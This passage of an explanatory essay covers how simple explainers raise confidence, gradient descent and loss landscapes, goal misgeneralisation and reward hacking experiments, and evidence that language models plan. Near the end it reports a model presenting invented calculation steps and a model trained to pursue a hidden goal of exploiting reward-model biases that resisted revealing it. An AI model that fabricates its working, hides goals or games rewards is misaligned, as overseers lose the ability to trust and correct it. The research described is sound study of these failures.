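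| Statement | Plain version | Scientific version |
|---|---|---|
| This summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| This summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| I can make a decision without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 |

The plain version clearly increased trust and had a smaller but statistically significant effect on confidence. The difference in willingness to decide without more information was not significant (p = 0.19). That rating arguably matters most in practice, since someone who feels too sure but checks before acting will often discover the mistake. Students who saw the plain version were also about as likely as the others to say they would look for more information. The wording may have made them cautious, because the statement about deciding without more information gave "talking to an expert" as an example of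 what they would be skipping. Earlier studies of text, which asked about a specific claim, did find that easy versions reduced people's wish to consult an expert.

Even after reading the plain version, the average student didn't agree that a two-minute summary was enough to evaluate a study, since the rating of 3.52 is below the scale's midpoint of 4. The plain version made students less doubtful, but it didn't make them confident. The experiment also didn't test whether students could evaluate the studies, so it can't show that their extra confidence was unjustified. That confidence looks unjustified because the plain version left out technical details that an expert would want, but students who couldn't follow a hierarchical regression had little use for those details.

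### Why easy explanations raise confidence

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. In the first, people find the summary easy to follow, conclude that the science behind it is equally simple, and so overrate their ability to judge it. Marta would be making this mistake if she thought language models were simple because the film-script example was.

The other mechanism is fluency, the feeling that mental work is easy. People process an easy text quickly, which makes its content feel familiar, and they tend to take familiar statements as true. They may also take the ease as a sign of their own knowledge. Unlike the first mechanism, fluency doesn't depend on what they believe about the subject's complexity. Marta could know that neural networks are complicated and still feel that she had grasped the main point.

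Telling people that a subject is complex should remove the easiness effect if they only misjudge complexity, but may not if the effect also comes from a feeling of fluency. When Scharrer and colleagues gave readers such a warning in 2014, the effect shrank only partly. This is consistent with both mechanisms contributing, although readers may simply have paid little attention to the warning.

Scharrer and colleagues found in 2021 that easy explanations had this effect only when the information agreed with what readers already believed. A reassuring explainer might therefore make people who were already relaxed about AI more confident but have little effect on people who were worried, and an alarming one could do the reverse. If that is right, the same video could make two viewers surer of opposite views, and an average across all viewers would not show it.

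Difficulty can also increase trust. In 2011 Thomm and Bromme found a "scientificness effect", in which readers rated texts as more credible when they contained references, details of methods and other marks of science. By that effect, the scientific version in Cologne should have been rated more credible, but it was rated less credible. Other comparisons have found the opposite, including one by Jonas and colleagues in 2023, in which scientific features raised credibility and plain language did not. The Cologne researchers suspect that their cartoon style made even the scientific version look less scientific. A video on neural networks can combine an easy style with marks of science by having a friendly narrator talk over matrices and Greek letters.

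### What people gain from a simple explanation

The best argument for simplifying is that people understand more. The Cologne students rated the plain versions easier to comprehend, though they took no comprehension test. Bredbenner and Simon (2019) had already found that video and plain-language summaries improved comprehension more than published abstracts did, among people in both scientific and non-scientific careers. Someone who knows more after a simple explanation should be more confident, so added confidence is a problem only if it exceeds what her knowledge justifies.

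Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025) tested this in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*. They gave American adults a 1,141-word introduction to natural selection or an equally long text about comets. Participants rated their confidence in their knowledge of natural selection before and after reading, and the researchers averaged the ratings across several questions into a score out of 100. Participants also took a 24-question test designed to detect misconceptions. The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting the test score, as a percentage, from the confidence score.

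In an experiment with 452 people, confidence rose by 11.9 points after the natural selection text and by 1.1 after the comet text. Those who read about natural selection also got two more test questions right, a gain of about 8 percentage points over the comet group. Their overconfidence was 16.6 points, compared with 13.7 in the comet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A further experiment with 450 people had a similar result. Compared with the comet text, the natural selection text raised confidence by about 9 points and test scores by about 11. Confidence rose slightly less than scores in this experiment and slightly more in the other, so there is no sign of a consistent gap. Withall and colleagues had thought the text would probably make people overconfident, which makes the result more convincing.

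This is the strongest evidence here against the second step, at least as a general rule about introductions. People were already overconfident about natural selection, and a good introduction left them better informed but about as overconfident as before. But the text came from a textbook, and the researchers left out distracting material that can inflate confidence. They note that a blog post promising to make its readers experts might have a different effect. They also compared the text with an unrelated one, whereas the Cologne experiment compared an easy version with a harder one. An introduction that doesn't change overconfidence could still leave readers more overconfident than a harder text on the same subject would.

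Muller's plain physics video may have done worse because viewers learned so little from it. Across these experiments, calibration seems to depend at least as much on how much people learned as on how confident they became.

### Warnings, a debiasing video and test scores

Researchers have looked for ways to keep the benefits of easy explanations without the excess confidence. About half of the Cologne students watched a four-and-a-half-minute video before the summaries that described the easiness effect, its causes and its dangers, and suggested ways to resist it. These students rated the summaries' credibility at 4.75, versus 4.90 among the others, and their own ability to evaluate the studies at 3.26, versus 3.33. Neither difference was significant, and the video didn't detectably help those who saw the plain versions either.

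The researchers had planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit. Videos that have reduced other biases were also much longer, often half an hour or more, and gave viewers realistic scenarios to work through. The Cologne video was itself a short, easy animation, so students may have followed it without difficulty and concluded that they now knew how to avoid the problem.

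Warnings have had mixed results. In a 2022 study by Scharrer and colleagues, labelling a text as disputed by fact-checkers made readers more sceptical and keener to consult an expert, but easy texts were more persuasive than hard ones with or without the label. Telling readers that a text's source had little credibility didn't remove this effect either. Withall and colleagues ended one version of their natural selection text with a warning that most non-experts don't have a good grasp of the subject, but readers can accept that and still think that they themselves now understand it. Confidence rose by 11.8 points with the warning and 13.9 without it, again a difference that could be chance.

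Showing people their own test results worked better. In the experiment with 450 participants, everyone took the test before reading, and half then learned their score and that the average was 10 out of 24. In that half, overconfidence fell from 15.3 points before reading to 3.8 afterwards. Among the rest, it barely changed, from 18.4 to 17.5. The feedback had no measurable effect on what people learned, so the improvement came from lower confidence. In the earlier experiment, taking the test without seeing a score had helped without changing confidence. It raised later test scores, perhaps because the questions gave people practice in recalling what they knew.

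The average was 3.8 points, but the standard deviation was about 22, so many people were still far too sure or not sure enough. Participants also answered the same 24 questions before and after reading, so those who knew their first score had a good basis for guessing their second. They may have become better at predicting their score on that test without becoming better at judging how well they understood evolution. To find out, researchers would have to give them new questions about natural selection and ask again how sure they were.

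## Gradient descent shown as a ball rolling downhill

An explainer about machine learning can do as well as the natural selection text only if its central picture leads people to true conclusions. For training, that picture is often a ball rolling downhill. It gets the broad idea right and several details wrong, but most of those details have little to do with AI risk. However, a viewer could easily conclude that a model with a low loss has learned what its developers wanted, and that conclusion does matter for AI risk.

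### The picture and its caveats

3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* (October 2017), the second chapter of its *Neural Networks* series, uses the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has 13,002 adjustable numbers, and a cost function, or loss, measures how badly it does on tens of thousands of labelled images. The lesson first replaces this function with a curve with a single input. The procedure starts at a random point, checks which way the curve slopes, takes a step downhill and repeats. The narrator tells viewers to picture a ball rolling down a hill, then moves on to a surface with two inputs.

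He also gives several caveats. The curve has many valleys, and the starting point determines which one the ball ends up in, which may not be the lowest. If the steps are too large, the ball can overshoot the bottom and swing back and forth around it. He says he draws two inputs only because 13,002 are hard to imagine, and he also describes the method without a landscape, as a list of 13,002 small nudges, each with a direction and a size. He specifies that lowering the cost improves performance "on the training data". A viewer who remembered all of this would have few false beliefs about training, but the ball is probably easier to remember than the caveats.

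### Steps that overshoot

The rule for changing a weight *w* is

new *w* = *w* − *η* × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the learning rate *η*, or step size, sets how far to move. With many weights, the same rule applies to all of them at once.

Suppose that there is one weight and the loss is a bowl, ½*λw*², where *λ* says how sharply the bowl curves. The gradient is *λw*, so each step multiplies *w* by 1 − *ηλ*. If *λ* is 10 and *w* starts at 1, the step size makes all the difference:

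| | *η* = 0.05 | *η* = 0.15 | *η* = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step multiplies *w* by | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| *w* after one step | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| *w* after two steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| *w* after three steps | 0.125 | −0.125 | −1.331 |

With the smallest step, *w* approaches the bottom from one side. With a step size of 0.15, it jumps across the bottom each time but still settles there. At 0.21, each jump lands higher on the opposite wall, and after twenty steps the loss has risen from 5 to about 226. The boundary between settling and diverging is *η* = 2/*λ*, which is 0.2 here.

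A real ball can also cross the bottom of a bowl, because it has built up speed. Friction gradually slows it, and it never climbs higher than the point where it was released. In plain gradient descent, *w* has no speed and doesn't pass through the points in between. It overshoots because the slope where it starts a step is a poor guide to the slope so far away. Some training methods add momentum, which makes them more like a ball, but they too diverge in a bowl that curves too sharply for the step size.

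### Valleys in thousands of dimensions

Pallav Sharda's *Think about local minima in thousands of dimensions* (2025) is one learner's account of being misled by the picture. Sharda imagined a surface over two inputs and thought that a model could get stuck in a "false bottom" and never reach the true one. Welch Labs' video *The Misconception that Almost Stopped AI* (2025) changed Sharda's mind. According to a summary of the video, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton at first dismissed gradient descent as a way to train neural networks for the same reason.

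The worry comes from thinking in too few dimensions. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin et al., 2014) argues that the usual obstacle is a saddle point, where the ground is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, as on a mountain pass. A level point is a true bottom only if the ground rises in every direction. If a fair coin toss decided whether the ground rose or fell in each direction, the chance of a true bottom would be one in four with two directions, but about one in 10^3,914 with the digit network's 13,002.

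That calculation is crude because the directions aren't independent and the odds change with the loss. In the theory that Dauphin and colleagues drew on, level points with a high loss almost always have a way down, while bottoms tend to have close to the lowest possible loss. The researchers found roughly this pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images. Saddle points still slow training because the ground around them is nearly flat. A long plateau can therefore look like a bottom.

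This helps explain why popular accounts differ. The 3Blue1Brown narrator says there is no guarantee of reaching the lowest valley, while the mathematics magazine Plus says gradient descent has "a really good chance" of finding it. A large network can often reach a very low loss without being at the lowest point, and a very low loss is what matters in practice.

### Pictures of the landscape

Researchers also draw loss landscapes of real networks. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) explains the usual method, which is to choose two directions in which to change the trained weights and plot the loss at each combination of the two changes. The result is a two-dimensional slice through a space with thousands or billions of dimensions.

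The slice can mislead even when every plotted value is correct. In many networks, multiplying the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves the network's behaviour the same but changes how steep the valley looks. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on small and large batches of examples and plotted the loss between the two solutions. The small-batch solution seemed to lie in the wider valley, but when they added a penalty on large weights, it seemed to lie in the narrower one. It made fewer errors on new images both times. Once they corrected for the size of the weights, wider valleys did go with fewer errors on new images.

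A plot along two random directions also shows almost nothing of the route that training took. In a space with 13,002 dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.007, where 1 would mean the same direction, so training plotted on random axes looks like an aimless wobble. Li and colleagues got better pictures by plotting the two directions in which the weights had moved most, which captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path. A two-dimensional picture can therefore be informative, but only if someone chooses the directions to answer a particular question.

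A smooth slope doesn't mean the model is good, either. *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) plots the loss along a straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. Earlier researchers had taken a lack of bumps along such lines as evidence that a task was easy to optimise. Vlaar and Frankle varied the data, the starting point, the network and the training method, mostly in image classifiers, and found that the shape of the loss along the line did not reliably predict accuracy on new images. For example, training on less data tended to smooth out the bumps while making the network less accurate.

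A more recent paper, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), changed the weights of language models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. In almost any random direction, the scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed, like a flat basin with steep sides. When the researchers searched for the most damaging direction instead, a small change destroyed the model's abilities. A slice of the landscape drawn in random directions would show the basin but not how little change is needed in the worst direction.

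### How the loss goes down

In the one-weight bowl, a step size of 0.21 is a mistake, and the standard theory assumed that successful training avoids such steps. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that successful training usually doesn't avoid them. They tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction and plays the role of *λ*. It rose during training until it reached 2/*η*, or 200 for a step size of 0.01, and then hovered there. When the sharpness exceeded this limit, the weights swung from side to side ever more widely, as in the bowl, and the loss jumped. But training didn't diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long run despite many rises.

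*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains this by noting that a real valley, unlike the bowl, curves more in some places than in others. The swings push the weights towards places with less curvature, where the swings die down. Averaging out the swings leaves a smooth path, the "central flow", along which the loss falls steadily, though not by the steepest route. The theory accurately predicted the long-run course of training for a variety of networks, but its derivation was informal and it covered only training that uses every example at each step. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) supplies a more formal derivation for landscapes with sharp valleys.

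Developers train language models on a batch of examples at a time, which makes each step noisier. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured curvature by finding how far a model's weights could move in the direction of the next update before the loss rose. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, curvature fell quickly at first and then rose through the rest of training.

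Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied much smaller language models. They found that training moved early from sharp regions to flatter ones, and describe this as contrary to the earlier finding of rising sharpness. The findings conflict less than this suggests, because Kalra and colleagues also saw an early fall, and the later rise they saw came while the developers were reducing the step size, which raises the limit of 2/*η*. Zhou and colleagues kept the step size constant after the start, and found that batch size then strongly influenced the width of the valley.

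Researchers now often picture training as movement through a river valley. *Through the River* (2025) describes a nearly flat valley floor, the river, that winds between steep walls through the space of possible weights. Large steps carry the model quickly down the river while it bounces between the walls, and smaller steps at the end bring it down to the floor. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) suggests that predictable text, such as facts, produces the river, while words that could easily have been different produce the walls. Experiments and a toy model give this idea some support, but it is still a hypothesis. Like the ball, the river valley describes how the loss falls but doesn't show what the finished model will do in a new situation.

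### Two functions with zero loss

A network can reach almost zero training loss without learning anything useful. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which gradient methods often reached zero or nearly zero loss even after researchers randomised the data's labels. If a photograph of a cat is as likely to be labelled "truck" as "cat", a network can still fit the training examples, but that won't help it classify new photographs.

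The same gap exists when every label is correct. Suppose that the training examples are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the right answer each time is the number itself. Two functions that fit are

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*g*(*x*) = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

The extra term in *g* is zero at 0, 1 and 2, so both functions have a loss of zero. The gradient of the loss is also zero, so gradient descent would change neither function. But at *x* = 3, *f* gives 3 and *g* gives 9. Multiplying the extra term by different constants produces functions that fit the three examples perfectly and can give any value at 3.

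More data helps, but functions other than *f* can still fit it. A fourth example at *x* = 3 rules out *g*, but *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) fits all four examples and gives 28 at *x* = 4, where *f* gives 4.

The algebra doesn't show that training will find *g*. Most people would guess *f*, and networks also arrive at some solutions far more readily than others, which is why they often do well on new examples. The network in the 3Blue1Brown lesson classified about 96% of new digits correctly. Developers routinely run such tests on examples held back from training, but these usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the tests can't distinguish two functions that differ only on examples from elsewhere.

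In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, the narrator had hoped that the network would build digits out of small edges and loops, but he found only loose, blobby patterns in the weights. When he then gave the network an image of random noise, it classified the image as a 5 with great confidence. Every training image had contained a digit, so nothing in the loss penalised confidence about an image without one.

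### The coin at the end of the level

An error on random noise looks like incompetence, but it is more worrying when a system stays competent and does the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In situations unlike its training, an agent keeps its skills but acts as if its goal were different from the one its developers rewarded.

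Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which uses a reward in place of the error score. The agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they later put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, just as *f* and *g* had the same loss.

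The reward was correct throughout, so checking it for mistakes would have found none. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which favoured the interpretation that the agent had learned to "go right" over the possibility that it was heading for the wall behind the coin. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

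Researchers found similar failures in other games. In one maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing.

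In CoinRun, performance improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze with a piece of cheese in the corner, where the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning, without reward, in levels with the coin elsewhere and came to go for the coin.

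These remedies worked because the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. Developers of a general assistant can't list every pair of goals that their training data fails to distinguish. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes. That argument is reasonable for advanced systems, but the agents in their experiments were playing arcade games.

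### A language model that learned to answer A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) presents a version of CoinRun for language models. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, rewarding correct answers. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the full reward by solving the problems or by choosing A every time. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

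The smaller models mostly learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. Guessing would have scored 25%, and the same model got about 67% when trained on shuffled answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate. The outcome varied with model family as well as size, and nobody could have predicted it from the reward, since choosing A was always correct in training.

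Some models could still do the mathematics. An automatic check of the numbers found that in about 29% of its test answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out the right number in its written reasoning and then picked the wrong option. Another language model, used to judge the reasoning, put the share at 43%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the automatic check gave 19% and the language model gave 66%, so the exact rates are uncertain. The automatic check found almost no such cases in either model after training on shuffled answers.

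The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. On a single test question with one harmful option and one honest one, the model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. One question can't reveal the model's values, but the result shows how a harmless shortcut in mathematics can produce a harmful answer elsewhere. Further training on shuffled questions removed the habit in some models and only reduced it in others.

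Mishra and colleagues deliberately made the answer always A, and a developer who noticed this would shuffle the options. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. The experiment shows that a perfectly correct training signal can leave a language model with the wrong rule, but not how often that happens in the far larger and messier training of commercial systems, where a coincidence in the data might be much harder to notice.

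### Which mistakes matter for risk

Most false beliefs that someone could take from the ball should have little effect on how dangerous they think AI is. If Marta believes that the loss falls at every step, or that the landscape really has two dimensions, she is wrong about how training proceeds but has little reason to fear AI more or less. Sharda's "false bottom" is slightly more relevant, because someone who thinks that training usually gets stuck may expect AI to stop improving, and so worry less. But anyone can check that belief against what current systems can do, without knowing any geometry.

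The belief that a low loss means success matters more, since it invites trust in the unfamiliar situations that worry people. The ball makes this belief tempting because it comes to rest at the bottom of the valley, where the job looks finished. The 3Blue1Brown narrator also remarks that once people see how learning works, it feels "a lot more like a calculus exercise" than like science fiction. That describes the procedure fairly, but Marta could take it as reassurance about the trained system, even though the calculus is just as ordinary when an agent learns to run past the coin as when it learns to go for it.

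She could also make the opposite mistake of deciding that, because the loss doesn't determine how a model behaves in new situations, the model must have learned some dangerous goal. Both *f* and *g* fit the three examples, and in CoinRun a small change to the training levels was enough to produce mostly the intended behaviour. To find out what a particular system does in a new situation, developers have to test it there or understand its workings well enough to predict its behaviour.

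None of this research tested what viewers infer from the ball. Sharda's account shows one learner drawing a false conclusion about local minima, and it doesn't address risk. The first step of the three-step hypothesis requires that explainers cause the belief that "low loss means it learned what we wanted." The experiments on networks establish that this belief would be false, but not that explainers cause it.

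3Blue1Brown's own material would make a good test. According to the chapter list on Class Central, a directory of online courses, the original video explains gradient descent and then analyses the trained network. The website puts that analysis in a separate lesson, so a reader can easily stop after the ball explanation. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the explanation alone, the explanation followed by the analysis showing that the network classifies noise as a 5, or an unrelated video. They could then describe the CoinRun training and ask participants where the agent will go when the coin is somewhere else, and how sure they are of their answer. If those who saw only the ball explanation were the most likely to answer "to the coin", and the surest of it, the result would support what critics of the picture suspect.

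## The claim that a language model only predicts the next word

Marta decided that AI was safe because it only fills in words. Her description is largely accurate, since for most of a language model's training, developers work to reduce its error in predicting the next word. Her conclusion about safety depends on several further steps, which are much weaker.

### What the model learns to predict

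In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers adjust the model to lower its cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 for that token, and three tokens with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 have an average loss of 0.73.

A model that always gives one word nearly all the probability can't reach the lowest average loss, because the same words can continue in different ways. Suppose that "tea" follows "a cup of" three times in four, and "coffee" follows it the rest of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56. If it gives "tea" 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01, its loss is lower when the next word is "tea", but the loss is 4.61 when the next word is "coffee", and the average rises to 1.16.

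Pretraining pushes a model towards good calibration about text, but not about facts, because the loss depends on what people wrote and not on whether they were right. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

### From probabilities to a reply

The trained network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the program that runs it converts the scores into probabilities:

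probability of a token = exp(score/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(score/*T*) over all tokens

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "Mary had a little", with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamb | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| dog | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| trouble | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

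The program usually draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Lowering the temperature makes the program choose the most probable token more often, and close to zero it picks "lamb" almost every time.

Two people can ask the same question and get different replies from the same weights, which complicates safety testing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a question 2% of the time, a tester who asks it 20 times has about a two in three chance of never seeing one.

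### Where the reassuring argument fails

Spelled out, Marta's reasoning goes like this:

1. Developers trained the model to predict text.
2. So predicting text is all it does.
3. So it can't plan, deceive or pursue goals.
4. So the risk is small.

The claim that a language model only predicts the next word is true of pretraining but leaves out post-training. In post-training, developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies, still using a next-token loss. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training makes the preferred kinds of reply more likely. After that, a probability of 0.87 for a token is the chance that the system will write that token next, and no longer a forecast of how some existing text continues.

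Post-training changes a model's weights, so a developer can't simply take it off like a layer of politeness over a neutral model, as people often imagine. Lin adds that there was no neutral model to begin with, because the pretraining text already reflects its writers' norms and omissions. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters outside the model interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Removing these filters doesn't remove all of the censorship, because some of it is in the weights. That part isn't permanent either, since independent groups reduced it by training the model further on factual answers, and the model kept its reasoning ability.

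The bigger problem is that "all it does" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. In the narrow sense, the network's only output is a list of probabilities for the next token, which is true even when the model is controlling other software. In the broad sense, the model gets those probabilities only from simple associations between words. The conclusion that a model can't plan depends on the broad sense, but the training task supports only the narrow one.

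A language model's output is a set of probabilities for the next token, but the model can do arithmetic to produce them. After "36+59=", a model lowers its loss by giving "95" a high probability, whether it memorised the sum or worked it out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found one set of calculations that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Together, the two gave 95.

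### Lin's four distinctions

Lin uses four distinctions to diagnose slogans about language models. The first is between the training objective and the deployed system. The second is between what the model has learned and the particular samples it produces. The third is among information in the model's weights, information in its current input, and information the company stores elsewhere. The fourth is between competence at tasks and agency.

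A language model learns the probabilities of rare continuations as well as common ones. The saying that a chatbot gives "the average of the internet" confuses these probabilities with the text sampled from them. Bland replies usually come from product choices, such as a low sampling temperature and post-training that favours cautious phrasing.

Marta's argument mostly confuses the training objective with the deployed system. A product can treat the model's text as a command. For example, when the model writes a search request, the program runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual questions in which search results improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. The weights were the same with and without the search results, so a description of their training could not have predicted the difference.

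The same loop lets a system plan in writing. The model can write a list of steps, and the program can feed the list back while the model carries them out. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 objection from Kambhampati and colleagues that a system can't be doing principled reasoning on its own if it takes the same time over every token. That fixed time does limit how much work the network can do for one token. But a system that writes down its intermediate results can spread a calculation over thousands of tokens, so the objection is much weaker against a deployed system than against a single prediction.

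### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers have also looked for planning that never appears in the text. Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that Claude didn't plan its rhymes and found that it did, as Anthropic describes in its plain-language account of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". To check whether the model had planned the rhyme, they searched for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to produce the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

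The researchers changed these features to test whether the model used them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. They repeated this in a random sample of 25 poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. The earlier words in the line changed as well. The "rabbit" features, for instance, had made the model more likely to write "like a", a comparison that "rabbit" could complete.

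This is strong evidence that the model planned ahead in some poems, but weaker evidence about how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The plain-language account leaves out the figure for poems and states that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", so a reader could easily become more confident than the researchers were.

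### Planning in models that anyone can inspect

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but several groups have since studied planning in open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A model must contain a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the representation must also shape the words leading up to it. Being able to predict later words from the model's internal activity isn't enough, because a researcher could do that with a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning.

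Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is about to write "accountant", but "a" if it is about to write "bookkeeper". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". Features representing the upcoming noun were active before the model wrote the article, and switching them off made models worse at choosing "an". Mid-sized models had similar features but often failed to choose "an". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified those features, the models chose "an" much more often.

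Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning more than one word ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen's tests of this gave mostly negative results. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't make the new ending any more likely, which they should have if the model had been writing towards it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model, and that planning increases with model size.

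Maar and colleagues found more evidence that models plan rhymes ahead. They studied 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and altered the internal activity at the end of the first line to push each model towards a different rhyme. After a line ending in "brick", one model normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When pushed towards words that rhyme with "pain", it ended the line with "sun and rain". The researchers also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. In every model, words with the original rhyme came up more often than chance, so the middle of the line must already have been suited to that rhyme. The effects were stronger in larger models and in those with post-training.

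The tests differed, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the lines, and that could have hidden a small contribution from the words in the middle.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that they could read information about a poem's coming rhyme from the larger models' internal activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, as many as 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, almost none did, although changing the activity at the rhyming word itself did work.

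Most of these models seem to keep referring back to "fright" until they need "night", rather than relying on a plan stored at the line break. Referring back could still influence the middle of the line, as Maar and colleagues found. A researcher who finds information about a future word inside a model therefore can't assume that the model uses it there. Ma and Rui's replacement test used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

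Nearly all of this evidence comes from rhymes and small grammatical choices. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar planning sites in code and in writing about cooking and found none. The search needed distinct features like those of rhyming sounds, so the result doesn't show that models can't plan in those subjects. All the open models were also modest in size by current standards. If planning keeps increasing with size, the experiments understate how much the largest models plan, by an unknown amount.

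### Deception and goals

Whether a model can deceive or pursue goals depends partly on what those terms mean, since both usually imply intentions. Lin distinguishes competence from agency and recommends keeping words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified roles in how a system works. Under that rule, someone could call a system deceptive without claiming that it has a mind, provided it reliably gives false accounts that serve some objective.

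Anthropic reports that when researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented invented steps as its working. Anthropic also reports an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting the biases of the models that scored its replies. This version was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features for the goal inside the network.

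The researchers gave the model that goal deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces hidden goals. But it does refute the claim that a next-token predictor can't have one, at least in the functional sense. That sense is arguably the one that matters for safety, because a system that conceals its objective can do damage whether or not it means to.

Even if a language model could do none of these things, the risk might not be small. A chatbot can hurt someone by giving dangerous medical advice without planning to, and a criminal can use a model to write thousands of fraudulent messages without the model having any goal of its own. The last step of the argument therefore fails too, and critics of language models were among the first to explain why.

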